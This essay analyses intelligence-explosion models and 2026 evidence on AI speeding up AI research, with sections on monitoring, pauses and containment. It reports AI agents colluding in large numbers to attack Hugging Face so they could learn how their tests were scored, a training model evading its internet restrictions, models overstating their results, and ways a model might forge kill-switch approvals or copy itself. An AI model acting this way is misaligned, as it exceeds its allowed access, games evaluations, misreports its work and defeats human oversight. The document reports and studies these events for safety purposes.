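Doubling a factory's workers and machines can at least double its output, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery between them. The standard model allows for some of this duplication by setting λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, below 1. Even so, adding researchers in this model can speed up progress without limit. If λ is 0.5, ten thousand times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast, and a hundred million times as many make progress ten thousand times as fast.

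Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines a factory that makes robots, where engineers are trying to lower production costs. However many engineers join the project, the factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes. Somebody has to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and the factory will probably need several rounds of this. An accurate simulator might let engineers test many changes at once, but they would have to build it first.

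He therefore adds to the model what he calls parallelization technology, which is whatever lets people or machines divide up research, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work together on a project, are an example. If a company has a million AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 10,000 of them, it has the equivalent of 10,000.

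Researchers cannot avoid waiting for earlier results by testing every possible AI model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store or test. Within a single training run, many calculations also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Faster chips would shorten that wait, while more chips would let a company run more experiments at once without shortening it.

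Coordination should be easier for machines than for people. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and results, so Trammell expects a large one-off gain when AI takes over from human researchers. But copies tend to think alike, as Lambert objected, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In time, developers might make AI teams more varied than human ones.

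After the one-off gain, the outcome depends on how quickly coordination keeps improving. If it improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard model's conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the software, an explosion takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate without causing endless acceleration.

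In Trammell's model, an explosion from software alone still will not happen if *r* is below 1, but it may also fail to happen if historical estimates put *r* above 1, because those estimates come from a time when researchers were scarcer than ways to coordinate them. His argument applies only to gains from having more researchers, not to gains from having more intelligent ones, and he lists better research judgement among the other ways AI could speed up progress.

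He says hardly anyone has studied how well AI research can be divided. Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and a fixed time to work on it. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then measure how much that size increased with better coordination tools.

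### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

Equations like the one that gives *r* treat self-improvement as continuous, with each improvement immediately starting to produce the next. Ord argues that this leaves out generation time, the time from one improved AI to the next one it helps build. Feedback between a microphone and a speaker has a similar delay. The sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before the system can amplify it again, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to notice, but in AI research one can last for months.

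If every round takes the same time, a singularity is impossible however much each round achieves. Suppose a round always takes three months and squares the AI's score on some measure of ability, starting from 2. The score rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in the first year. After two and a half years it has 309 digits. It is still finite, because only ten rounds have taken place and each produced a finite score. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

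Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient for a singularity. The first, which he calls the Zeno condition, is that infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time. Rounds of 6, 3, 1½ and ¾ months, and so on, each half as long as the last, meet it because together they take only 12 months. Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's feedback loops became infinite because their rounds shrank in this way. Rounds of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the *n*th lasting 12/*n* months, do not meet it, because their total length grows without limit and only a finite number fit before any given date. Even so, more than 12,000 rounds would have taken place after ten years, the latest lasting about 43 minutes.

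The second is the boundlessness condition, which requires the AI's ability to rise past every finite level as the rounds continue. The gains can shrink from one round to the next, as long as their sum eventually passes any number. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on meet this condition, but gains of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on shrink too quickly, and their sum never exceeds 2.

| Length of successive rounds | What each round does to ability | Result |
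|---|---|---|
| 3 months every time | squares it | no singularity |
| 12, 6, 4, 3… months | squares it | no singularity |
| 6, 3, 1½, ¾… months | adds 1, ½, ⅓, ¼… | singularity after 12 months |
| 6, 3, 1½, ¾… months | adds 1, ½, ¼, ⅛… | ability never rises by more than 2 |

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. In the second row, ability grows very quickly without reaching infinity, while in the third it grows slowly but reaches infinity within a year.

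This casts doubt on singularities in models that ignore generation time, including the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which reaches one within six years. It gives much less reason to think that progress would be slow. In Ord's example, an AI's ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, there would never be a singularity, but the AI would be about 310 times as capable after a year.

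It also makes an approaching singularity hard to detect. Both conditions concern everything that happens from now on, so a few months of measurements can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about what comes next. Measurements showing that rounds keep getting shorter would still be evidence for an explosion, but Ord warns that current measurements are too rough to predict the outcome if the true values are near the borderline.

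### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks generation time probably has a minimum. Some feedback loops are very short. An agent can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

He therefore suggests that an explosion might have several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, the growth rate becomes steady again, now at the pace of machine research. Eventually, improvements get harder to find and AI's ability levels off.

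Suppose each round of improvement makes AI 50 per cent better, the first round takes six months, and each later round is 20 per cent shorter than the last. If this could continue for ever, there would be a singularity after 30 months. But suppose no round can take less than a month. The rounds would reach that minimum after about 26 months, when AI would be 38 times as good as at the start. The rate of improvement would have risen from about 2.3-fold a year, when people did the work, to about 130-fold a year. Another year at that rate would make AI roughly 5,000 times as good as at the start, unless progress had already begun to level off.

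How far AI improves matters as well as how fast. Ord complains that people often picture the result of an explosion as all-knowing and perfectly rational. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments, and could not predict everything in a chaotic system such as the weather. An explosion might also stop far short of that ideal because neural networks, silicon chips or the available data had reached their limits. Two explosions starting from different systems might end at different levels. The mathematics does not show whether progress would stop before AI could overpower people.

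### Measures that go to infinity when ability does not

A rising number can look like an intelligence explosion when an AI is only becoming more reliable at a limited set of tasks. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. A system with a 90 per cent success rate averages ten tasks per failure. At 99 per cent it averages 100, and at 99.9 per cent, 1,000. If it becomes perfect, the number is infinite. On a graph, this would look like a singularity, even though the success rate has only risen from 90 to 100 per cent.

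METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of the tasks a model can complete, behaves in much the same way. An AI with an infinite time horizon could perfectly complete the kind of tasks METR tests, however long they were. It might still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples, learning on the job or having original ideas, and another system might do harder tasks with much less computing power. A measure of efficiency could be similarly misleading, because even with unlimited computing power, today's systems might not learn skills for which there is no clear way to score the answers.

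It matters whether the measure covers the abilities people are worried about, not which scale it uses. Different units can make the same progress look linear or exponential, as with chess ratings, but the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity, so a log scale doesn't remove a singularity. A regulation based only on METR's time horizon could set off a false alarm while AI still had serious weaknesses, or miss rapid progress in an ability that METR's tasks don't test.

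### How short can a generation get?

If rounds cannot shrink to nothing, the practical question for governments is how short they can get. In the example above, where each round improves AI by 50 per cent, AI would improve about 130-fold in a year if a round took one month, but only about fivefold if it took three.

Training runs can already take that long or longer, and Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much this would hold back an explosion. Developers can avoid a full run by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, and they can make training more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 700-fold in seven years. But developers can use such savings to train more capable models, in which case runs stay as long as before. An AI that cared only about speed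 could use the savings to shorten its runs instead, up to the point where shorter training produced a worse researcher. The gains found by AI itself can be much smaller. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind whose discoveries reduced a language model's training time by 1 per cent, a reduction that would have to be repeated 69 times to halve it.

Ord proposes that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows. Companies already know when each run starts and ends, so this would be much easier to report than *r*. But a company that improves one model a little every day has no clear generations, and a short generation matters little if it barely improves the AI. Reports would therefore be more useful if they also included how much each generation improved the AI. Chan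 and colleagues recommend that companies report how far they are held back by compute, data, tasks that humans still do, and slow processes such as training runs.

A government could also set a minimum generation time itself, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would do for major new models.

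## What measurements inside AI companies show

Most of the evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development is inside AI companies. In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published some of it, and Anthropic let outsiders examine much more. All three companies use AI for much of the work of building AI, but they report very different effects on the pace of progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

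The most thorough study is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and the company's spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

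METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

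METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If both estimates are right, then without AI's help Anthropic would now be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

People outside Anthropic cannot see part of the speed-up. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

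The index could exaggerate the change. It measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR thinks Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 per cent higher than the one METR used, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. But the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical usefulness grew, and some growth rates rose further in the most recent data.

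Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research, such as a new training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration when reasoning models appeared in 2024, mainly in programming and mathematics. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially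 sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR lives on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it would not want to lose the access and free use of models that AI companies give it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might appeal to investors. But the result was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slowdown while the assessment was under way. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

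Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company can meet by either observing the acceleration or expecting it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore largely a forecast and only weakly confirms METR's estimate.

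### Anthropic's own figures

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Company leaders had given a figure of 90 per cent or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share of its code contributions in September at over 90 per cent.

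A more direct measure is the share of research that Claude leads. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Favaro and Wright of Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Chan and colleagues cite the same work but date the 1 per cent figure to March. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings used in this estimate, so any tendency to give Claude too much credit would inflate it.

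A large share of the work does not imply an equally large gain in speed. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Anthropic's staff also use Claude as an assistant on work they lead themselves, so the true gain could be larger. Employees told METR that this kind of assistance accounts for most of the acceleration, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

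Anthropic's most striking experiment gave Claude a whole research project. The problem was whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Researchers measured two reference scores. The floor was the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. They then calculated

share of gap recovered = (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

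A team of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who worked for about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and shared their findings with one another.

The agents also had much more time, working a total of 800 hours against perhaps 80 for two people in an ordinary working week. But their computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so a company could afford to repeat this on many problems. More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents may have found methods that suited that test in particular.

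Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best Claude model beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude might help researchers avoid mistakes, but the test gives no reason to think it would choose better than they do overall.

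The gains were largest on the task with the simplest goal, making a small AI training program run faster. Anthropic regularly gives its models this task. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures depend heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so they do not mean that full training runs could become 52 times as fast.

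### Why more code is not faster progress

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its engineers now produce eight times as much code as they used to. The introduction to its June essay compares the present with a baseline of 2021 to 2025, while the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The 2024 baseline is clearer because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and started to rise in 2025.

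According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If Anthropic counted code the same way both times, output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. METR's estimate of overall progress over the past year is about double, so code output has grown much faster than overall progress.

In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa suggested several explanations. AI may use more lines of code than a person would for the same job. It may also write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. Researchers may also be writing programs for fun. Even code that works may not be good enough to use. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests in a standard benchmark.

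Writing code faster may not speed up research as much, because researchers also have other work to do. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every program needs a fixed amount of thinking and discussion, then even an AI that wrote all the code instantly could at most double the number of finished programs. A reader of Kwa's note used this argument to conclude that an eightfold rise in code would be impossible under those conditions unless some of the code was wasted. Kwa thinks people can partly replace other work with more code. On his assumptions, the eightfold rise means that coding agents probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

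Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates of their own productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. By October, employees using the best internal model put the figure at about 12 times in informal polls. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

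Making staff faster also speeds up the whole company by a smaller factor, because research needs compute as well as people. Anthropic estimated that its staff would have to become about 40 times as productive, roughly ten times the boost it had observed, for its overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fivefold speed-up of staff would be enough, while Kwa guesses 3.5-fold. The table shows what each estimate implies if overall progress rises as a fixed power of staff productivity.

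| Productivity needed to double progress | Pace if staff are 4 times as productive | Pace if staff are 12 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (Kwa) | 2.2 times | 4.0 times |
| 5-fold (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 40-fold (Anthropic) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

Even if the employees' reports about themselves were accurate, progress could be anywhere from slightly faster to four times as fast. Anthropic's capability index is therefore more informative than the polls, despite its faults.

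### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and to investment in its organisation, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

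Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, broadly defined, a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements may be true. Google released several models between the report and the interview, and AI's contribution could have grown in that time. AI can also be responsible for much of a company's progress without speeding that progress up. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without AI, and AI's help might only keep it steady. However, the October report included measurements and the November remark did not, so the report deserves more weight for the period it covers.

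It is unclear why Google and Anthropic differ. Anthropic may use AI better, or may have trained its models more heavily on the kinds of task in its index. The two companies' figures are also not comparable, even after subtracting one from 100, because Anthropic's 26 per cent is a share of research and development work and Google's 88 per cent is a share of code changes. An outside assessment of Google with the same access METR had at Anthropic would help to explain the difference.

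OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration*, on 6 September 2026. The company announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

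OpenAI also reported that every category of research activity it tracks had increased since the start of the year. Like lines of code, research activity can grow much faster than useful discoveries. OpenAI set the goal and judged for itself that it had met it, and it has a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead. But it has also published weaknesses, including one noted by Chan and colleagues: GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the account came out at the same time as an essay in which Pachocki warned of the dangers of acceleration and called for a slowdown.

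### Controlled tests of AI researchers

Experiments can compare AI with people on the same research problem, which company statistics cannot do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI and people choose experiments and learn from them. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran every experiment so that programming skill would not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

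This result challenges the common view that people will keep an advantage in research judgement. It also affects the argument about compute, because learning 2.3 times as much from each experiment is similar to having 2.3 times as many computers for experiments. But choosing experiments within a given task is easier than deciding which task is worth doing, and eight tasks are a small sample of AI research.

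Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the problem.

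In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering. The original researchers read the results and rejected both. Two projects are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and people who have spent months on a question may judge others' work on it harshly. But these researchers knew the subject well enough to notice errors that an automatic score would miss.

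AI did best in these tests when it could measure its own success. The agents in Anthropic's experiment could see how much of the gap they had recovered, and *TasteVal* gave the models a defined task. Inventing a new training method also has a measurable goal, but a model may need many experiments before it can tell whether an unfamiliar idea is promising. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, by contrast, had to produce something experts would believe.

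In Epoch AI's test, the models' reports also overstated what they had achieved. If people have to check every claim, an AI that runs ten times as many experiments may mostly give them more to check, but unchecked false results could mislead the next round of research. Making models more honest might therefore speed up self-improvement as much as giving them better ideas.

These models will also soon be out of date. Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, while *TasteVal* used a newer model. A low score in October 2026 is good evidence that the tested model could not do a task, but weak evidence about what the companies' unreleased models could do at the time.

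### What AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, and the interviewees disagreed widely about timelines.

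The interviews are evidence only of opinion. They took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. The interviewers invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Seven came from a search for people who had published on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and others through personal recommendations. Company researchers know more about their own systems than outsiders do, but they may be inclined to believe that their work is about to change the world.

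Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the best AI systems for research to themselves. They thought a company might gain more by using scarce compute for its own research than by selling access, and would not want to help its competitors. Others pointed out that companies need revenue and investors, and so have a reason to release their best models. METR's finding that unreleased models raised its estimate of acceleration suggests that a gap of at least some months has opened between what insiders and outsiders can see.

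### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

A company can use AI to go faster without having a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. Whether this happens depends on three quantities multiplied together:

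strength of the loop = returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better software.

The acceleration is self-sustaining when the product of the three quantities is above 1. The first is *r* in the standard model. That model assumes full automation, in which software that is twice as good provides twice as much research effort, so the other two quantities multiply to 1 and only *r* matters. While people still do part of the research, software that is twice as good provides less than twice as much effort, and the acceleration can fail to sustain itself even if *r* is above 1.

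In July, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity rises 9 per cent per index point, compared with the 15 per cent they thought necessary. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a loop strength of 0.6. Over a ten-point improvement, productivity would rise about 2.4-fold at 9 per cent a point and fourfold at 15 per cent.

A loop of that strength can still make a large difference. If an outside input, such as extra staff, improves software by 1 per cent, the better software leads to a further improvement of 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on. The total is

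1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 2.5 per cent.

If people and compute kept growing at their usual rates, software progress could therefore settle at 2.5 times its rate without the loop. A loop strength of only 0.5 would be enough for a doubling. METR's finding that progress had doubled is compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself, in which case progress would slow down if the company stopped adding people and compute.

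The effect grows rapidly near the threshold. At a strength of 0.9, the total would be 10 per cent, and at 1 the total would have no limit. A strength of 0.9 would need 13.5 per cent per point, and the difference between 9 and 13.5 is well within the estimate's possible error. Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calculation "very loose" in a METR note on the paper and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Both work at METR, so their paper is not entirely independent of the assessment of Anthropic.

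Cunningham and colleagues' estimate also predates much of the evidence from Anthropic, and the effect was already increasing when they made it. By the autumn, Chan and colleagues thought newer systems were probably approaching the threshold. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

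Crossing the threshold temporarily might produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute, training would be only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other process. AI is likely to help most with changes that are easy to test, such as making a program run faster, but some of these have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double its speed by using them more efficiently.

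A growth spurt and the start of an intelligence explosion could look the same on an index for several months. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know which parts of AI development are improving and how much compute companies use to run AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that compute use. METR saw Anthropic's spending on AI agents, but no outsider has comparable figures for all the leading companies.

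## Whether an explosion could be stopped once under way

An intelligence explosion might look like an ordinary period of fast growth for its first few months. To stop it, people would have to recognise it, decide to act, halt the machines doing the research, and keep them halted for as long as the danger lasted. Different people control each of these steps. A company's monitoring team may notice a problem first, but a board or a government may have to make the decision, data-centre operators run the machines, and only states can make foreign rivals stop too.

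### What a delay costs

At the current rate, AI software becomes twice as efficient about every 4.5 months. If a government takes six months to decide whether to stop, software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient in that time. If AI research were going ten times as fast, efficiency would double about every two weeks. The same six months would then contain 13 doublings, making software roughly 10,000 times as efficient. To keep the gain to 2.5 times, the government would have to decide in 18 days.

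Even careful measurement can take longer than that. METR's staff spent 78 days at Anthropic before finishing their assessment, which would have been long enough for almost six doublings at ten times today's pace.

These figures assume a steady pace. In the version of the growth model with an *r* of 1.39 and a λ of 1.40, research becomes ten times as fast less than two months before the model reaches a singularity. If a government began a six-month inquiry at that point, the inquiry would be unfinished when the singularity arrived. The delay would matter less if training runs were long. If every new AI model took three months to train, only two generations could appear in six months, and officials might have time to examine both.

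Governments and companies can save most of this time by deciding in advance who will stop what, and on what evidence, but such a rule is useful only if somebody notices the evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the best-documented failure to contain AI systems so far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes what the agents did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Many of the agents that started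 looking for ways to cheat had accidentally received impossible tasks. About 700 joined the attack, mostly to find out how the tests were scored. Agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

The agents began talking to one another on the evening of 8 July and began the attack on 11 July. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, and their messages dropped sharply towards the end of 13 July. METR does not know why so many runs ended then, so the timing is not evidence that anyone stopped the attack.

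CyberScoop reported that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company accepted that some of these earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner. If research moved at ten times today's pace, more than four doublings would occur during two months of missed signals.

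The incident was also hard to understand afterwards. METR had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Anyone deciding within hours whether to stop such a group would probably need the same kind of help. The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential information, though METR found that the removals did not affect its conclusions except where it said so. METR accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It also said it worried that a report like this might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

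The agents were trying to pass a test, and they could do nothing more once their runs ended. A system trying to survive would have had a reason to copy itself elsewhere before then. The incident shows that containment can fail, but it was an easier case than the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

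### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a safer way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work job by job.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a broader pause, in which the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company cited the attack and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own safety policy. The pause was partial; Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned training runs remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

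OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It expanded the monitoring, which then used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covered. Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

A real test came a month later, on 20 September, when a model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. But the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours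 later, NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reported. Nearly all of the delay came from deciding whether to stop the run and then stopping it. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, OpenAI missed its deadline by roughly two hours.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. After the July attack, it had removed many of the connections that models might use to reach the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. It now had its own AI agents test the remaining connections, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When training resumed, OpenAI blocked internet access altogether.

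### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. If a monitoring system or a member of staff orders a stop, Control Room cancels the number and the model produces nothing more for that job.

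OpenAI put the check beside the model because researchers constantly rewrite the code for their jobs, and a faulty job might ignore an order to stop. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent approvals to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. The September delay was about 250 times as long, so a fast switch would have helped only if staff had known to use it. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system.

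Control Room also depends on OpenAI owning the computers, because a copy of a model running on somebody else's machines could act without its approval. Refusing all requests during a breakdown protects against accidents, but a model good enough at hacking might forge an approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes several other layers of protection, including virtual machines and networks cut off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of them. These tests are useful, but they can find only the weaknesses that today's models can exploit.

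### When only one company stops

OpenAI's pauses worked in the sense that the company stopped and restarted its models when it chose. It could do this because the models were still on its own computers and did not resist.

Its rivals carried on. A few days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right about its own safeguards, but the disagreement shows that two companies can judge the same danger very differently when each decides for itself.

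The faster research moves, the further a company falls behind its rivals if it pauses alone. At today's pace, rivals' software gets about 6 per cent better (0.08 of a doubling) during an 11-day pause. At ten times that pace, it would become about 1.7 times as good (0.8 of a doubling). A company might therefore be willing to pause over a security problem now but not over the same problem during an explosion.

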